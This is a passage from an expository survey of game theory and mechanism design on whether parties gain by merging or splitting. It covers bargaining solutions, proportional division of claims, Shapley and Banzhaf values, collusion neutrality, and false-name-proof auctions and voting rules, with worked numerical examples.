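The drawback is that a group also gains from members who contribute nothing. Suppose two people divide 1 unit equally, and the second then forms a group with a third person whose consent nobody needs. In Vidal-Puga's game, the first person's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, the second person's rises to 7/12, and the third person gets 1/12. Vidal-Puga defends this by citing Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz's observation that having to check with a spouse can strengthen a bargainer, because the other side has to convince two people. That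 is plausible if the spouse can refuse. But if group size counts regardless of what the members contribute, people also have a reason to recruit or invent members.

### Contracts, separate markets and internal votes

In pure bargaining, a group can lose by sending one representative, but it can sometimes gain if its members commit to a suitable contract. In *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, Imai recalls an earlier result with Naoki Watanabe that forming groups has no effect on the outcome if utility is proportional to money and group members can still act individually. Imai then considers three people dividing 1 unit of money. The first person's utility is the amount received, and each of the other two has utility equal to the square root of the amount they receive. Separately, they get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If the last two send one representative with the same square-root utility,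 they get only 1/6 each.

Now suppose they sign a contract that gives one of them 0.6y² when their joint share is y, and the other the rest. The first member's utility is then the square root of 0.6y², or about 0.77y, which is proportional to y. This member now bargains like someone who doesn't mind risk, and the other accepts whatever this member accepts. In Imai's game, the pair gets 2/3. The contract divides it into 0.27 and 0.40, so both members get more than the 1/4 each would have got separately.

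Like the promise of an equal split, this contract rules out some agreements in advance, but it hurts the outsider instead of the group. It works only if the members are committed to it. Most of its terms cover joint shares that never occur, so nobody in the group has much reason to object to them when signing. Imai finds such a commitment unnatural and suggests studying groups that divide their share only at the end.

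Merging can also benefit a group when its members face different opponents. *Buyers' Alliances for Bargaining Power* (Chae and Heidhues, 2003) studies two separate markets, each with one supplier and one buyer who divide a fixed benefit. The buyers can form an alliance that negotiates with both suppliers and splits the proceeds equally. Each supplier still faces a single counterpart, so neither gains an extra voice relative to the buyers.

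The alliance can help its members in two ways. While it negotiates with one supplier, it can count on the proceeds from the other, so a failed negotiation does less harm. The members also share the loss from any failure, so each risks half the amount twice instead of the full amount once. Both can make risk-averse buyers bolder, though Chae and Heidhues show that risk aversion alone doesn't guarantee either effect. They prove that the alliance benefits its members for a standard class of risk-averse utility functions.

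For a numerical illustration, suppose each market has 1 unit to divide, the suppliers' utility is proportional to money, and the buyers' utility is the square root of money. A buyer who bargains alone gets 1/3 under the Nash solution. In an alliance, let x be the buyers' share in one market and y their share in the other. Each member gets (x + y)/2 if both deals succeed and y/2 if the first fails. The Nash solution in the first market therefore maximises

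$$\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{x+y}{2}}-\sqrt{\tfrac{y}{2}}\right)(1-x),$$

taking y as given. The two markets are identical, so x and y must be equal, which gives about 0.46. Each buyer's share rises by more than a third, although the alliance hasn't changed what either market produces. Chae and Heidhues, in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, apply the same reasoning to American cable companies, which negotiate with a different broadcaster in each city.

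A group's bargaining strength also depends on how it decides. If a group of three ratifies a deal by majority vote, the other side has to satisfy only two members and can offer the third very little. Requiring unanimity can strengthen the group, because the other side has to satisfy every member, but it also makes failure to reach a deal more likely. *Group Bargaining* (Yoo and Sethi, 2024) examines how these procedures affect the group's power and the inequality among its members. In its model, two countries negotiate a treaty that creates winners and losers within each country.

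Uncertainty about the opponent can make a group even tougher. In *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group* (2023), the members disagree about which deals are acceptable and don't know how determined the other side is. They all favour more aggressive offers than they would make alone, because the response reveals how determined the opponent is, and that information reduces disagreement within the group. These offers also raise the risk that the negotiations fail.

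### Groups that can walk out together

So far, Ann and Ben could do nothing without Cara. If they can leave and cooperate without her, they may have good reasons to act together. In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Vohra and Ray (2025) let every subgroup threaten to leave. A subgroup blocks an agreement if it has an alternative that is strictly better for each of its members. Their solution is the unblocked agreement that maximises the usual product of individual gains. Compte and Jehiel (2010) had reached a similar solution in *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution* by studying a game in which, each round, a randomly chosen player proposes a team and a division of its surplus.

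Vohra and Ray derive the solution from versions of Nash's axioms and a new one about scaling up payoffs. The solution's main feature is that a subgroup's threat changes the outcome only if the subgroup could get more by leaving, whereas an individual's disagreement payoff can raise her share even when she already gets more than that payoff. In the division of 12 units, a disagreement payoff of 3 raised Ann's share from 4 to 6. But if Ann and Ben could leave together with 7 units to divide as they like, the threat would have no effect, because they already get 8 between them. If they could leave with 10, the outcome would be 5, 5 and 2, which gives them just enough to stay.

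A subgroup leaves only if every member gains, so satisfying one member is sometimes enough to prevent it from leaving. Suppose Ann and Ben, two members of a group of three, could leave with exactly 5 each but could not transfer money between themselves. An equal division would give all three people 4 each, so Ann and Ben would leave. If Ann instead gets 5 and the other two get 3.5 each, she gains nothing by leaving, and Ben can't leave without her. The solution allows either this agreement or the one that favours Ben.

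If Ann and Ben could get 7 units without Cara, whether they gain by merging depends on when they would receive those units. If they receive them whenever the talks fail, 7 is the merged party's disagreement payoff. The merged party then keeps 7 and takes half of the remaining 5, for a total of 9.5, compared with the 8 they get separately. In general, if they can get v without Cara, the merged party receives 6 + v/2, so merging pays when v is more than 4. But if they receive the 7 units only by breaking off the talks themselves, 7 is just the minimum the merged party will accept. It would otherwise get 6, so it receives 7, which is less than the 8 they would get separately.

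This fits the conclusion of *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox* (Chae and Heidhues, 2001) that forming a coalition doesn't benefit its members in pure bargaining but can in other situations. A group whose members can achieve something by themselves has more bargaining power than their separate vetoes provide.

Cooperation within a group can also help outsiders for reasons unrelated to the number of voices. Vohra and Ray give the example of three countries controlling pollution. Each country benefits equally from the total effort of all three, and an effort of z costs z³/3 when the countries have the same technology. Countries that sign an agreement choose the efforts that are best for them as a group.

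| Who signs | Each signatory's payoff | Outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 2.67 |
| Two countries | 2.89 | 3.50 |
| All three | 3.46 | – |

When two of the three countries cooperate, both gain, but the third gains more because it gets cleaner air without extra effort. When all three cooperate, each would rather be the outsider, since it can expect the other two to keep cooperating. Each would need 3.50 to stay, or about 10.5 in total, but full cooperation produces only 10.4. The agreement therefore breaks up, and the two countries that still cooperate end up with less than the one that left.

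## Can a rule for dividing money resist both merging and splitting?

When people hold fixed claims on a sum of money, proportional division resists both merging and splitting, and under mild conditions it is the only rule that does. When people create value by working together, a rule can resist both only if it lacks some basic property, such as paying out exactly what they produced.

In a claims problem, the money available, called the estate, is less than the total claims. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, defines a rule as a way to divide the whole estate so that nobody pays in and nobody gets more than they claim. In the table, c is a person's claim, and λ is the number that makes the awards add up to the estate. The estate is 100, and two people claim 100 each before one of them splits into two claimants who claim 50 each.

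| Rule | Award for a claim of c | Claims of 100 and 100 | Claims of 100, 50 and 50 | Total for the claimant who split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal awards | c or λ, whichever is smaller | 50, 50 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Equal losses | c − λ, but never below 0 | 50, 50 | 66.7, 16.7, 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Proportional division | λc | 50, 50 | 50, 25, 25 | 50 |

The equal awards rule therefore rewards splitting. The equal losses rule rewards merging, since two people with claims of 50 can raise their total from 33.3 to 50 by pooling them. The two rules are mirror images, because equal losses divides the shortfall the way equal awards divides the estate. *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* (de Frutos, 1999) proves that a rule resists merging exactly when its mirror image resists splitting. Proportional division is its own mirror image, so if it resists one, it also resists the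 other.

Some rules reward splitting in some cases and merging in others. One is the Talmud rule, which Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied in 1985. When the estate is at most half the total claims, the rule gives claimants equal amounts, except that no one gets more than half their claim. When the estate is larger, claimants bear equal losses, except that no one loses more than half their claim. Suppose four people claim 100, 200, 300 and 400. With an estate of 400, the largest claimant gets 125, but could get 175 by splitting into two claims of 200. With an estate of 700, the two smallest claimants get about 167 in total, but could get 200 by merging.

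### Why awards must be proportional

De Frutos proved that proportional division is the only rule that resists both merging and splitting in every claims problem. The theorem assumes that awards are never negative and add up to the estate. It doesn't need to assume that people with equal claims get equal awards, because that follows from resistance to merging and splitting.

Suppose Ann and Ben each claim 60 and Cara claims 80. If Ben merges his claim into Cara's, Ben and Cara's combined award can't change, so Ann's award can't change either. If Ann then splits her claim equally with Ben, the claims are 30, 30 and 140, and Ann and Ben together get what Ann got originally. The same claims result if Ann merges her claim into Cara's and Ben then splits his equally with Ann, so Ann and Ben together must also get what Ben got originally. Ann's and Ben's original awards are therefore equal.

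With an estate of 100, we can now cut the original claims into ten claims of 20. Equal claims get equal awards, so each piece gets 10. Ann and Ben have three pieces each and Cara has four, so they get 30, 30 and 40. If the claims have no common unit, we can compare each claim with slightly smaller and slightly larger fractions of the total. A larger claim can't get a smaller award, so each claim's award must lie between the awards for those two fractions, which approach the proportional share as the fractions get closer to the claim.

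The general reason is that a group's total award can depend only on its total claim. Fix the estate E and the sum of all claims C, and let g(x) be the award for a claim of x. Two people with claims of x and y get g(x) + g(y) separately and g(x + y) after merging, so

$$g(x+y)=g(x)+g(y).$$

A function with this property is a straight line through zero unless it has no upper or lower bound on any interval. Since g(C) must equal E, the award is g(x) = xE/C.

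Economists have gradually reduced the conditions this theorem needs. Barry O'Neill proved the first version in 1982, and Youngsub Chun improved it in 1988. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai give the weakest conditions in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (2005). All four versions in the table assume that the awards add up to the estate.

| Theorem | Resistance to merging and splitting by | Other conditions |
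|---|---|---|
| O'Neill | Groups of any size | Names don't matter, some continuity, and people with zero claims don't affect the others |
| Chun | Groups of any size | Names don't matter, and some continuity |
| de Frutos | Groups of any size | No negative awards |
| Ju and colleagues | Pairs | Awards have some upper or lower bound, as explained below |

The last condition, which excludes the erratic functions, only has to hold for one person, over some range of claims with the same total. There must also be at least three potential claimants, whereas the earlier theorems assumed an unlimited number. Calleja and Llerena Garrés (2022), in *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems*, weaken the strategic requirement in another way, by considering only merging and splitting by identical claimants. This still singles out proportional division if all claims are positive rational numbers.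 To cover other claims, they add either continuity or the condition that a larger claim never lowers a person's award.

### Moving claims without changing the number of people

People could also transfer part of a claim to someone else without changing the number of claimants. Resisting such transfers is a weaker requirement. Equal division, which gives everyone the same amount regardless of their claims, resists transfers but rewards splitting. With at least three claimants and the same mild bound on awards, Ju and colleagues prove that the rules that resist transfers have two parts, one that can depend on who a person is but not on their claim, and one that is proportional to the claim.

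Suppose a government redistributes income and wants no group to gain by shifting income among its members. If it also rules out negative final incomes and gains from giving income away, it must tax everyone at the same rate and return the money in lump sums, which can differ between people. Under a progressive tax, a couple taxed as individuals can save money by shifting income to the lower earner.

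Claims can also be of several types. Suppose a bankrupt firm with 100 to pay out owes 60 to bondholders and 80 to stockholders, and bonds have priority. Resistance to transfers then requires that bondholders get their full 60 and stockholders get half of what they claim, however the claims are divided among people. The rule is proportional within each type but doesn't have to treat all types alike.

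The same mathematics applies when the claimants are possible states of the world and the awards are probabilities. If several forecasters assign probabilities to three or more states, a weighted average of their forecasts gives an event the same probability whether we treat it as one state or several. Ju and colleagues recover Kevin McConway's earlier theorem that only weighted averages do this when the group's probability for an event must depend only on the forecasters' probabilities for that event.

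### Resisting only one move

Sometimes only merging or only splitting is possible. De Frutos mentions married taxpayers who can choose to file jointly, which is a merger, but can't split themselves into more taxpayers. Banks, on the other hand, can split a claim by transferring parts of it to subsidiaries.

A much larger family of rules resists either merging or splitting. De Frutos studies rules that are continuous, treat equal claims equally and satisfy settlement consistency. Peyton Young showed in 1987 that these are the rules that give each person an award h(λ, c), where c is the person's claim and λ is the same for everyone. Such a rule resists merging exactly when h is concave in the claim, meaning each extra unit of claim adds no more to the award than the last. It resists splitting exactly when h is convex, meaning each extra unit adds at least as much as the last. The function h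 is concave for equal awards and convex for equal losses. If h is both concave and convex, and gives nothing for a claim of zero, the award must be proportional to the claim.

Proportional division has a drawback for those who think very large claims shouldn't fully count. Aumann and Maschler argued that equal division makes sense when the estate is no larger than the smallest claim, because the part of a claim that exceeds the whole estate is irrelevant. With an estate of 100 and claims of 100 and 300, they would give each person 50, while proportional division gives 25 and 75. We could cap every claim at 100 before dividing proportionally, but the larger claimant could then split into three claims of 100 and still get 75.

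### When people create value together

In a claims problem, each person has one number, their claim, and people who merge add their claims together. But when people create value together, what each person contributes depends on who else is there. A cooperative game describes this by assigning every coalition S a worth v(S), the amount of money its members can obtain by themselves.

Under the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, each person gets the average amount they add when people join one at a time in a random order. The Banzhaf value gives each person their average contribution to all coalitions of the others, weighting each coalition equally. The Shapley payoffs always add up to the worth of the whole group, but the Banzhaf payoffs usually don't.

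Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara can produce 1. In one game, all three must agree, and in the other, any two are enough. The Shapley value gives each person 1/3 in both. The Banzhaf value gives each person 1/4 in the first and 1/2 in the second. If Ann and Ben merge, their total changes as follows.

| Rule | All three must agree | Any two are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3 before, 1/2 after | 2/3 before, 1 after |
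| Banzhaf value | 1/2 before, 1/2 after | 1 before, 1 after |

The fall in the first game is the joint-bargaining paradox. In the second game, Ann and Ben compete to be Cara's partner before they merge. After they merge, they can produce everything without Cara, so she gets nothing.

Cave (1980), in *Losses Due to Merger*, gives an exact test for any game with three players. Under the Shapley value, two of them gain by merging if and only if

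$$v(1)+v(2)+v(3)+v(1,2,3)<v(1,2)+v(1,3)+v(2,3).$$

The pair's gain from merging is the right side minus the left side, divided by six. The left side is 1 in both games. The right side is 0 when all must agree, so the pair loses 1/6, and 3 under majority rule, so the pair gains 1/3. The test is the same whichever two players merge, so if one pair would gain, every pair would. Roughly, a pair gains by merging when the third player's presence makes the two need each other less.

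Cave also applies the test to trade among three people who each own one unit of a different good. Nobody can produce any value alone, and any two can produce 1. If all three can produce 2, a pair that merges raises its combined share from 1.33 to 1.5. If all three can produce 4, merging lowers the pair's share from 2.67 to 2.5. Whether a pair should merge therefore depends on what all three can produce together, even when the pair can produce the same amount by itself.

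The random arrival rule is a counterpart of the Shapley value for claims problems. Claimants arrive in random order, and each takes their full claim until the money runs out. With two claims of 100 and an estate of 50, each person gets 25 on average, but someone who splits their claim in half gets an average total of 33.3. With an estate of 150, the same split reduces that person's average from 75 to 66.7.

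### Where the effect of a merger comes from

Dividing a game's worth into Harsanyi dividends shows why the two values behave differently. A coalition's dividend is the part of its worth that doesn't come from smaller coalitions inside it. When all three must agree, the whole group has a dividend of 1 and every other coalition has 0. Under majority rule, each pair has a dividend of 1, so the whole group's dividend is 1 − 3 = −2.

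van den Brink (2009), in *Comparable Axiomatizations of the Myerson Value, the Restricted Banzhaf Value, Hierarchical Outcomes*, writes both values in terms of these dividends. If D(T) is the dividend of a coalition T with t members, each member gets

$$\frac{D(T)}{t}\ \text{(Shapley)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{D(T)}{2^{\,t-1}}\ \text{(Banzhaf)}$$

from that coalition. A person's payoff is the sum of these amounts over all the coalitions they belong to.

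If Ann and Ben merge, any coalition of t members that included both now has t − 1. Under the Shapley value, their combined share of its dividend changes from 2/t to 1/(t − 1), which is smaller if the coalition also has outsiders. They then lose if the dividend is positive and gain if it is negative. Under the Banzhaf value, their combined share stays the same, because 2/2^(t−1) equals 1/2^(t−2). Under both values, their share from coalitions that included only one of them does not change.

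The Banzhaf value is neutral only for mergers of two players. If Ann, Ben and Cara all merge in the game where all must agree, their total rises from 3/4 to 1. A more basic problem is that the shares may not add up to the money available. Before that merger they total only 3/4, so a quarter of the money is left unpaid, and under majority rule they total 3/2 when there is only 1 to divide.

### Three properties that conflict

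van den Brink (2012), in *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks*, proves that no rule for these games satisfies three apparently reasonable conditions. The payoffs must add up to the worth of the whole group, a player who adds nothing to any coalition must get nothing, and two players' total payoff must not change if they agree to act as one. The last condition is collusion neutrality. In one version of it, both players stay in the game, but neither contributes to a coalition unless the other is also there.

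Three players are enough to show the conflict. Suppose Ann and Ben can produce 1 together and Cara adds nothing, so Cara gets 0. If Ben and Cara agree to act as one, Ben contributes only when Cara is present, so all three are needed to produce 1. Neutrality requires that the agreement leave Ben and Cara's total unchanged, so it equals what Ben got in the partnership with Ann. The same argument, starting from a partnership between Ann and Cara, shows that this total also equals what Cara got in that partnership.

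Ben and Cara thus get the same amount in their partnerships with Ann, so Ann gets the same amount in both. Likewise, Ben gets the same amount in both of his partnerships, and Cara in both of hers. If their payoffs are a, b and c, then a + b = a + c = b + c = 1, so each person gets 1/2. When all three must agree, every pair's total must therefore also be 1/2. The totals of the three pairs add up to 3/2 and count each person twice, so the three payoffs add up to 3/4, although there is 1 to divide.

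In *Inclusive Collusion Neutrality on Networks*, Cho and Ju (2016) reach the same contradiction when collusion lets either partner bring in the other's resources in the other's absence. The conflict therefore arises whether players collude to exclude each other or to include each other.

Each of the standard rules violates one condition. The Shapley value violates neutrality, and the Banzhaf value violates full division. Equal division pays people who add nothing, but meets the other two conditions as long as the colluding players still count as two people. *Efficiency and Collusion Neutrality of Solutions for Cooperative TU-Games* (van den Brink, 2009) shows that a linear rule satisfying neutrality and full division must divide the total by weights fixed in advance, so what each person contributes has no effect on their share. A rule is linear if payoffs add up when two games are combined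 and grow in proportion to the stakes.

Limiting who can collude can remove the conflict. Suppose the players form a connected network and only connected groups can collude. Cho and Ju prove that, for their type of collusion, the three conditions are compatible exactly when the network has no cycles. One solution puts a chosen player at the top of the network. Each player then gets the worth of the branch that starts with them, minus the worths of the separate branches directly below them. When a connected group colludes, the terms for branches inside the group cancel out, so its total stays the same.

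This neutrality depends heavily on who is at the top. If Ann, Ben and Cara must all agree and Ann is at the top, she gets the entire 1. Averaging over all choices of top player gives each of them 1/3, and the average still satisfies the three conditions.

### Payoffs that nobody would leave

Knudsen and Østerdal (2005), in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, study actual mergers, which reduce the number of players. They prove that no rule that ignores players' names can resist both merging and splitting in every game with a nonempty core, meaning every game where the money can be divided so that no coalition could get more by leaving.

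The proof uses two groups of identical people. Suppose three people are each worth 2 alone, any pair is worth 4, and all three together are worth 6. Each must get 2, so if two merge, the merged player must get 4 and the other player 2. Now suppose four people are each worth 1 alone, any pair is worth 2, any three are worth 3, and all four together are worth 6. Each must get 1.5, so if three merge, the merged player must get 4.5.

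A third game connects the two. Its players have the following worths.

| Coalition | Worth |
|---|---|
| Ann or Ben alone | 1 |
| Cara alone | 2 |
| Ann and Ben | 4 |
| Cara with either Ann or Ben | 3 |
| All three | 6 |

If Ann and Ben merge, they face Cara in the same two-player game as the merged pair in the first case. They must therefore get 4 in total, which means 2 each, and Cara gets 2. But if Ben and Cara merge, the game is the same as after three people merge in the second case, so they must get 4.5, which is more than the 4 they got separately.

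In these games, a rule that must choose core payoffs can resist neither merging nor splitting. Suppose Ann can produce 1 with either Ben or Cara, but Ben and Cara can produce nothing without her. The only core payoff gives Ann everything, because Ben and Cara can always undercut each other. If Ben and Cara merge, they become as strong as Ann, so a rule that ignores names gives Ann 1/2 and the merged player 1/2. In another of Knudsen and Østerdal's examples, a player who gets 2.5 can gain by splitting into three smaller players, because the only core payoff then gives them 3 in total.

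One kind of resistance becomes possible in convex games, where people add more to a coalition the larger it already is. The most equal payoff in the core resists merging in these games. Knudsen and Østerdal also find a core rule that resists splitting if everyone can produce something alone. The Shapley value resists neither merging nor splitting in convex games. With four people who are worth 1 alone, 3 in pairs, 6 in threes and 9 together, two of them can raise their total from 4.5 to 4.67 by merging. With three people who are worth 1 alone, 2 in pairs and 6 together, a merged pair can raise its total from 3.5 to 4 by splitting.

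### Fixed groups and weights for size

Guillermo Owen proposed a value in 1977 for people who are already divided into groups. As with the Shapley value, people arrive in random order, but the members of a group arrive one after another. The order of the groups is random, and so is the order of members within each group. A group's total is therefore what the Shapley value would give it if each group were a single player.

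When all three people must agree and Ann and Ben form a group, the Owen value gives them 1/4 each, as does Chae and Heidhues's bargaining solution. Under majority rule, the Owen value gives Ann and Ben 1/2 each and Cara nothing. The Owen value therefore changes how a group divides its total, not how the total responds to a merger. Suppose Ann and Cara can produce 1 without Ben, all three can produce 2, and no other coalition can produce anything. Ann and Ben's group gets 1, and Ann gets 3/4 of it and Ben 1/4 because Ann could produce 1 with Cara alone.

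Weighted Shapley values change the totals by dividing each dividend in proportion to weights instead of equally, so a merged group can have a weight equal to its number of members. When all three must agree, Ann and Ben's merged party has a weight of 2 against Cara's 1 and gets 2/3, the same total as when they are separate. Under majority rule, however, the merged pair can produce the whole 1 without Cara, so it gets all of it even with these weights, up from the 2/3 Ann and Ben get separately.

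This is because size weights correct only some of the dividends. The table shows what share of a coalition's dividend the merged pair gets if the coalition originally had t members.

| Original coalition | Before the merger | After, equal weights | After, weights by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained both Ann and Ben | 2/t | 1/(t − 1) | 2/t |
| Contained only one of them | 1/t | 1/t | 2/(t + 1) |

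With size weights, merging doesn't change Ann and Ben's combined share if every dividend that either of them shares with outsiders involves both of them, as in pure bargaining. Otherwise, size weights can reward a person for recruiting someone who adds nothing. If Ann and Cara produce 1 together, each gets 1/2. If Ann merges with Ben, who contributes nothing, their party has a weight of 2 and gets 2/3. Vidal-Puga's bargaining game, which also protects groups by counting their members, has the same weakness.

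### Other theories in which mergers backfire

Cave collects examples of losses from merger to show that they aren't specific to one theory. Earlier work by Stephen Salant, Sheldon Switzer and Robert Reynolds had found that merging firms could earn less than they did as competitors. One possible response was to reject their use of Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own action.

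In one of Cave's examples, three people each choose between two actions. In equilibrium, Ann and Ben get 2 each and Cara gets 1. Ann and Ben have a joint action that would raise their total from 4 to 6 if Cara didn't change hers, but neither has an incentive to take part in it when they act separately. If they merge and can commit to acting together, Cara expects the joint action and changes her own. The merged pair then gets 0 instead of 4, and Cara gets 2.

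The core can give a similar result. In 1973, Aumann described a market in which forming a monopoly adds only one outcome to the core, and the monopolists do worse in that outcome than under competition. He argued that the core measures what a coalition can guarantee itself, whereas monopoly power comes from what the monopolist can prevent others from getting. The Shapley value accounts for that power because it depends on what a person adds to coalitions of others, but it can still penalise a merger.

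## How can a party gain by splitting itself, and what prevents it?

A party can gain by splitting when a rule gives every participant a separate say and nobody checks whether the participants are independent of each other. It can send extra negotiators, invent bidders or voters, or divide its voting weight among several names. Someone who draws voting districts can get a similar advantage without adding participants.

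### Sending more negotiators

Under the Nash solution, as the division of 12 units showed, a second negotiator with the same interest raises a side's share from 1/2 to 2/3. If two sides divide 1 unit of money and the first sends k negotiators who all benefit from its whole share x, the solution maximises

$$x^k(1-x),$$

which gives x = k/(k + 1), or 9/10 with nine negotiators.

If the two sides send p and q negotiators, the first side gets p/(p + q), the same as under the weighted Nash solution with weights p and q. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proved that replication produces exactly the two-party solutions that satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry. So if one side gets two-thirds, an observer can't tell from the split alone whether that side was the stronger bargainer or just sent two negotiators to the other side's one.

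Extra negotiators can also offset risk aversion. In the tariff talks with the European Union, the country with utility √t got a tariff of only 0.33. If it sends two negotiators who both have that utility, the product of utilities becomes (1 − t) · √t · √t = (1 − t)t, and the tariff rises to 0.5.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution still gives the first side 1/2, however many copies there are, if each copy receives the full payoff of the side that split, as Kalai assumed. If the copies divide that payoff among themselves, as in Thomson's version, there are k + 1 parties with equal prospects, and k of them belong to the side that split.

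| Share of the side that splits | 1 negotiator | 2 negotiators | 9 negotiators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, shared or divided payoff | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, shared payoff | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, divided payoff | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

In *Replication invariance on NTU games*, Calvo Ramón, García and Zarzuelo (2001) call the two kinds of replication non-conflictual and conflictual, and extend both to games in which smaller groups can achieve something on their own. In *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions*, Thomson argues that Kalai's version suits only state-controlled economies, because elsewhere it restricts people's behaviour too much.

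Two lawyers who represent one client share a payoff, because the client receives a single settlement. If a firm instead splits into two subsidiaries, they divide the payoff, because each signs its own contract, and the owner collects from both. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution protects the other side against the first kind of split but not the second, so a party that can choose how to split will form subsidiaries unless someone can rule that option out.

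The other side can split too. Suppose each negotiator costs 0.01 units. If both sides send 25, neither can gain by sending one more or one fewer. Each side still gets 1/2 but has spent 0.25 on negotiators. If each negotiator costs c, each side sends about 1/(4c) of them, so whenever c is low, the two sides together waste about half of what they are dividing. Lowering the cost only increases the number of negotiators. Splitting stops when the cost reaches 1/6, which is what a second negotiator adds to a side's share when the other side has only one.

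### Inventing bidders

Creating a second identity online may take only a new email address. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, call an auction false-name-proof if bidding truthfully under a single name is a bidder's best strategy whatever the others do.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction gives the goods to the bidders who value them most in total and charges each winner for the loss their presence causes the others. Truthful bidding is always best if nobody can use false names. Suppose Ann values each of two goods at 7 and both at 14, while Ben wants only the pair and values it at 12. Ann wins both goods and pays 12, because without her Ben would have won the pair, which he values at 12.

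Ann can instead bid under two names, offering 7 for one good under the first and 7 for the other good under the second. Both bids win. Without the first bid, the other bidders could get a total value of at most 12, from Ben's bid. With it, they get 7, from Ann's second bid. Ann therefore pays 12 − 7 = 5 under the first name. She pays 5 under the second name by the same calculation, so she gets the same two goods for 10.

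Changing the payments can't solve this problem. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no false-name-proof auction of several goods always gives them to the bidders who value them most. Suppose there were such an auction, and two real people each valued a different good at 7, while Ben valued the pair at 12. If the first person valued their good at only 5.1, they would still have to win, because 5.1 + 7 is more than 12. The auction couldn't charge them more than 5.1, or they would do better to stay away. It also couldn't charge them more than 5.1 if they valued the good at 7, because they could claim to value it at 5.1. The same limit applies to the second person.

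Ann could pose as these two people and pay at most 10.2, so the auction must charge her no more than 10.2 when she bids honestly. Now suppose Ann values the goods at only 5.5 each, or 11 together. Ben should win with 12. But Ann can claim to value them at 7 each, win both and pay at most 10.2, which leaves her a profit of at least 0.8. So she gains by lying, which contradicts the assumption.

The problem arises because Ben wants the items as a pair. If only one of Ann's names bids against him, the highest total value stays at 12. Adding her second name raises it to 14. Yokoo and colleagues show that the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction is false-name-proof if a bidder never adds more value when more bidders are already present. An auction of identical units meets this condition if no bidder values an additional unit more than the one before.

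### Inventing voters

Majority rule gives people an obvious reason to vote twice. A rule that removes this incentive without discouraging anyone from voting must ignore repeated ballots, as *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* proves for rules that choose a single winner. Suppose a new voter submits the same strict ranking as someone who has already voted. If both prefer the new result, the first voter could have gained by casting the extra ballot under a false name. If both prefer the old result, the new voter would have done better not to vote. The result must therefore stay the same.

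The outcome then depends only on which ballots occur. If one person prefers A and another prefers B, swapping the names of the options produces the same two ballots, so a rule that treats the options alike must declare a tie or pick one at random.

A rule that ignores repeated ballots can still reward splitting if people can cast different ballots under different names. For example, suppose a rule chooses at random, with equal chances, among all the options that receive at least one vote. Ann has utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 for A, B and C. If she votes for A and the only other voter chooses C, her expected utility is 0.5. If she also votes for B under a false name, each option has a 1/3 chance and her expected utility rises to 0.63.

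Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, identified all the rules that also prevent this, treat voters and options equally, and give nobody a reason to abstain. Each such rule picks an option at random with some fixed probability. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and elects the one that every ballot ranks higher, or tosses a coin between them if the ballots disagree.

With two options, the most responsive of these rules picks the one everyone prefers, if there is one, and otherwise tosses a coin. With more options, even one that everyone ranks first can lose. If there are ten, for example, it can win only if the draw includes it, which happens at most 20% of the time.

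A rule can avoid the coin toss by favouring one option. Some of Chambers's partial priority rules, for example, keep the status quo unless everyone votes for change. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* describes rules for voters who choose a set of projects and judge each one separately. These rules fund a project if at least one person votes for it, or only if everyone does, so one person can force a project through or block it.

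### What if extra votes cost something?

Even a small cost for casting extra votes makes better rules possible. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, assume that each of two options has supporters who gain 1 if it wins, and that every ballot after a person's first costs c. An extra ballot must not raise an option's chance of winning by more than c, or a supporter would cast it. A tie gives each option a chance of 1/2, so a lead of m votes can raise the leader's chance to at most 1/2 + cm. The best rule gives the leader this maximum chance, capped at 1, except that it always elects a unanimous choice.

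Near-ties are rare in large electorates, so the probability that this rule elects the majority's choice approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. But supporters can still gain by sharing the cost of extra ballots. With c = 0.15 and two votes on each side, if two A voters each buy another ballot, A's chance rises from 50% to 80%, and each of them gains 0.30 for a cost of 0.15.

When k supporters of an option share the price c of an extra ballot, each pays only c/k. A rule that prevents this cooperation can let the extra ballot raise the option's chance of winning by at most c/k. The table shows the chance that the majority's choice wins under the best rule for each case, with c = 0.15.

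| Votes | Extra votes are free | Each buyer pays alone | Buyers share the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 50% | 65% | 54% |
| 60 to 40 | 50% | 100% | 56% |
| 600,000 to 400,000 | 50% | 100% | 56% |

The last column doesn't improve with larger electorates, because larger groups can share the cost more widely. The outcome depends roughly on the ratio between the two sides. Wagman and Conitzer prove that when c is 0.1 and each voter's chance of favouring A is between one-third and two-thirds, this rule picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time in very large electorates.

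The value of c also depends on how much a voter has at stake. If an account costs $1 and a decision is worth $1,000,000 to a voter, c is one in a million for that voter. Unless the vote is unanimous, a rule that removes that voter's incentive to buy votes can't make a lead of fewer than 500,000 votes decisive.

### Splitting a fixed weight

Shareholders and political parties can have different voting weights. When one splits, the total weight of its pieces is no greater than before, and if all the pieces vote together, the split never changes which side wins. But a party can still gain money by splitting when people divide money according to voting power rather than weight.

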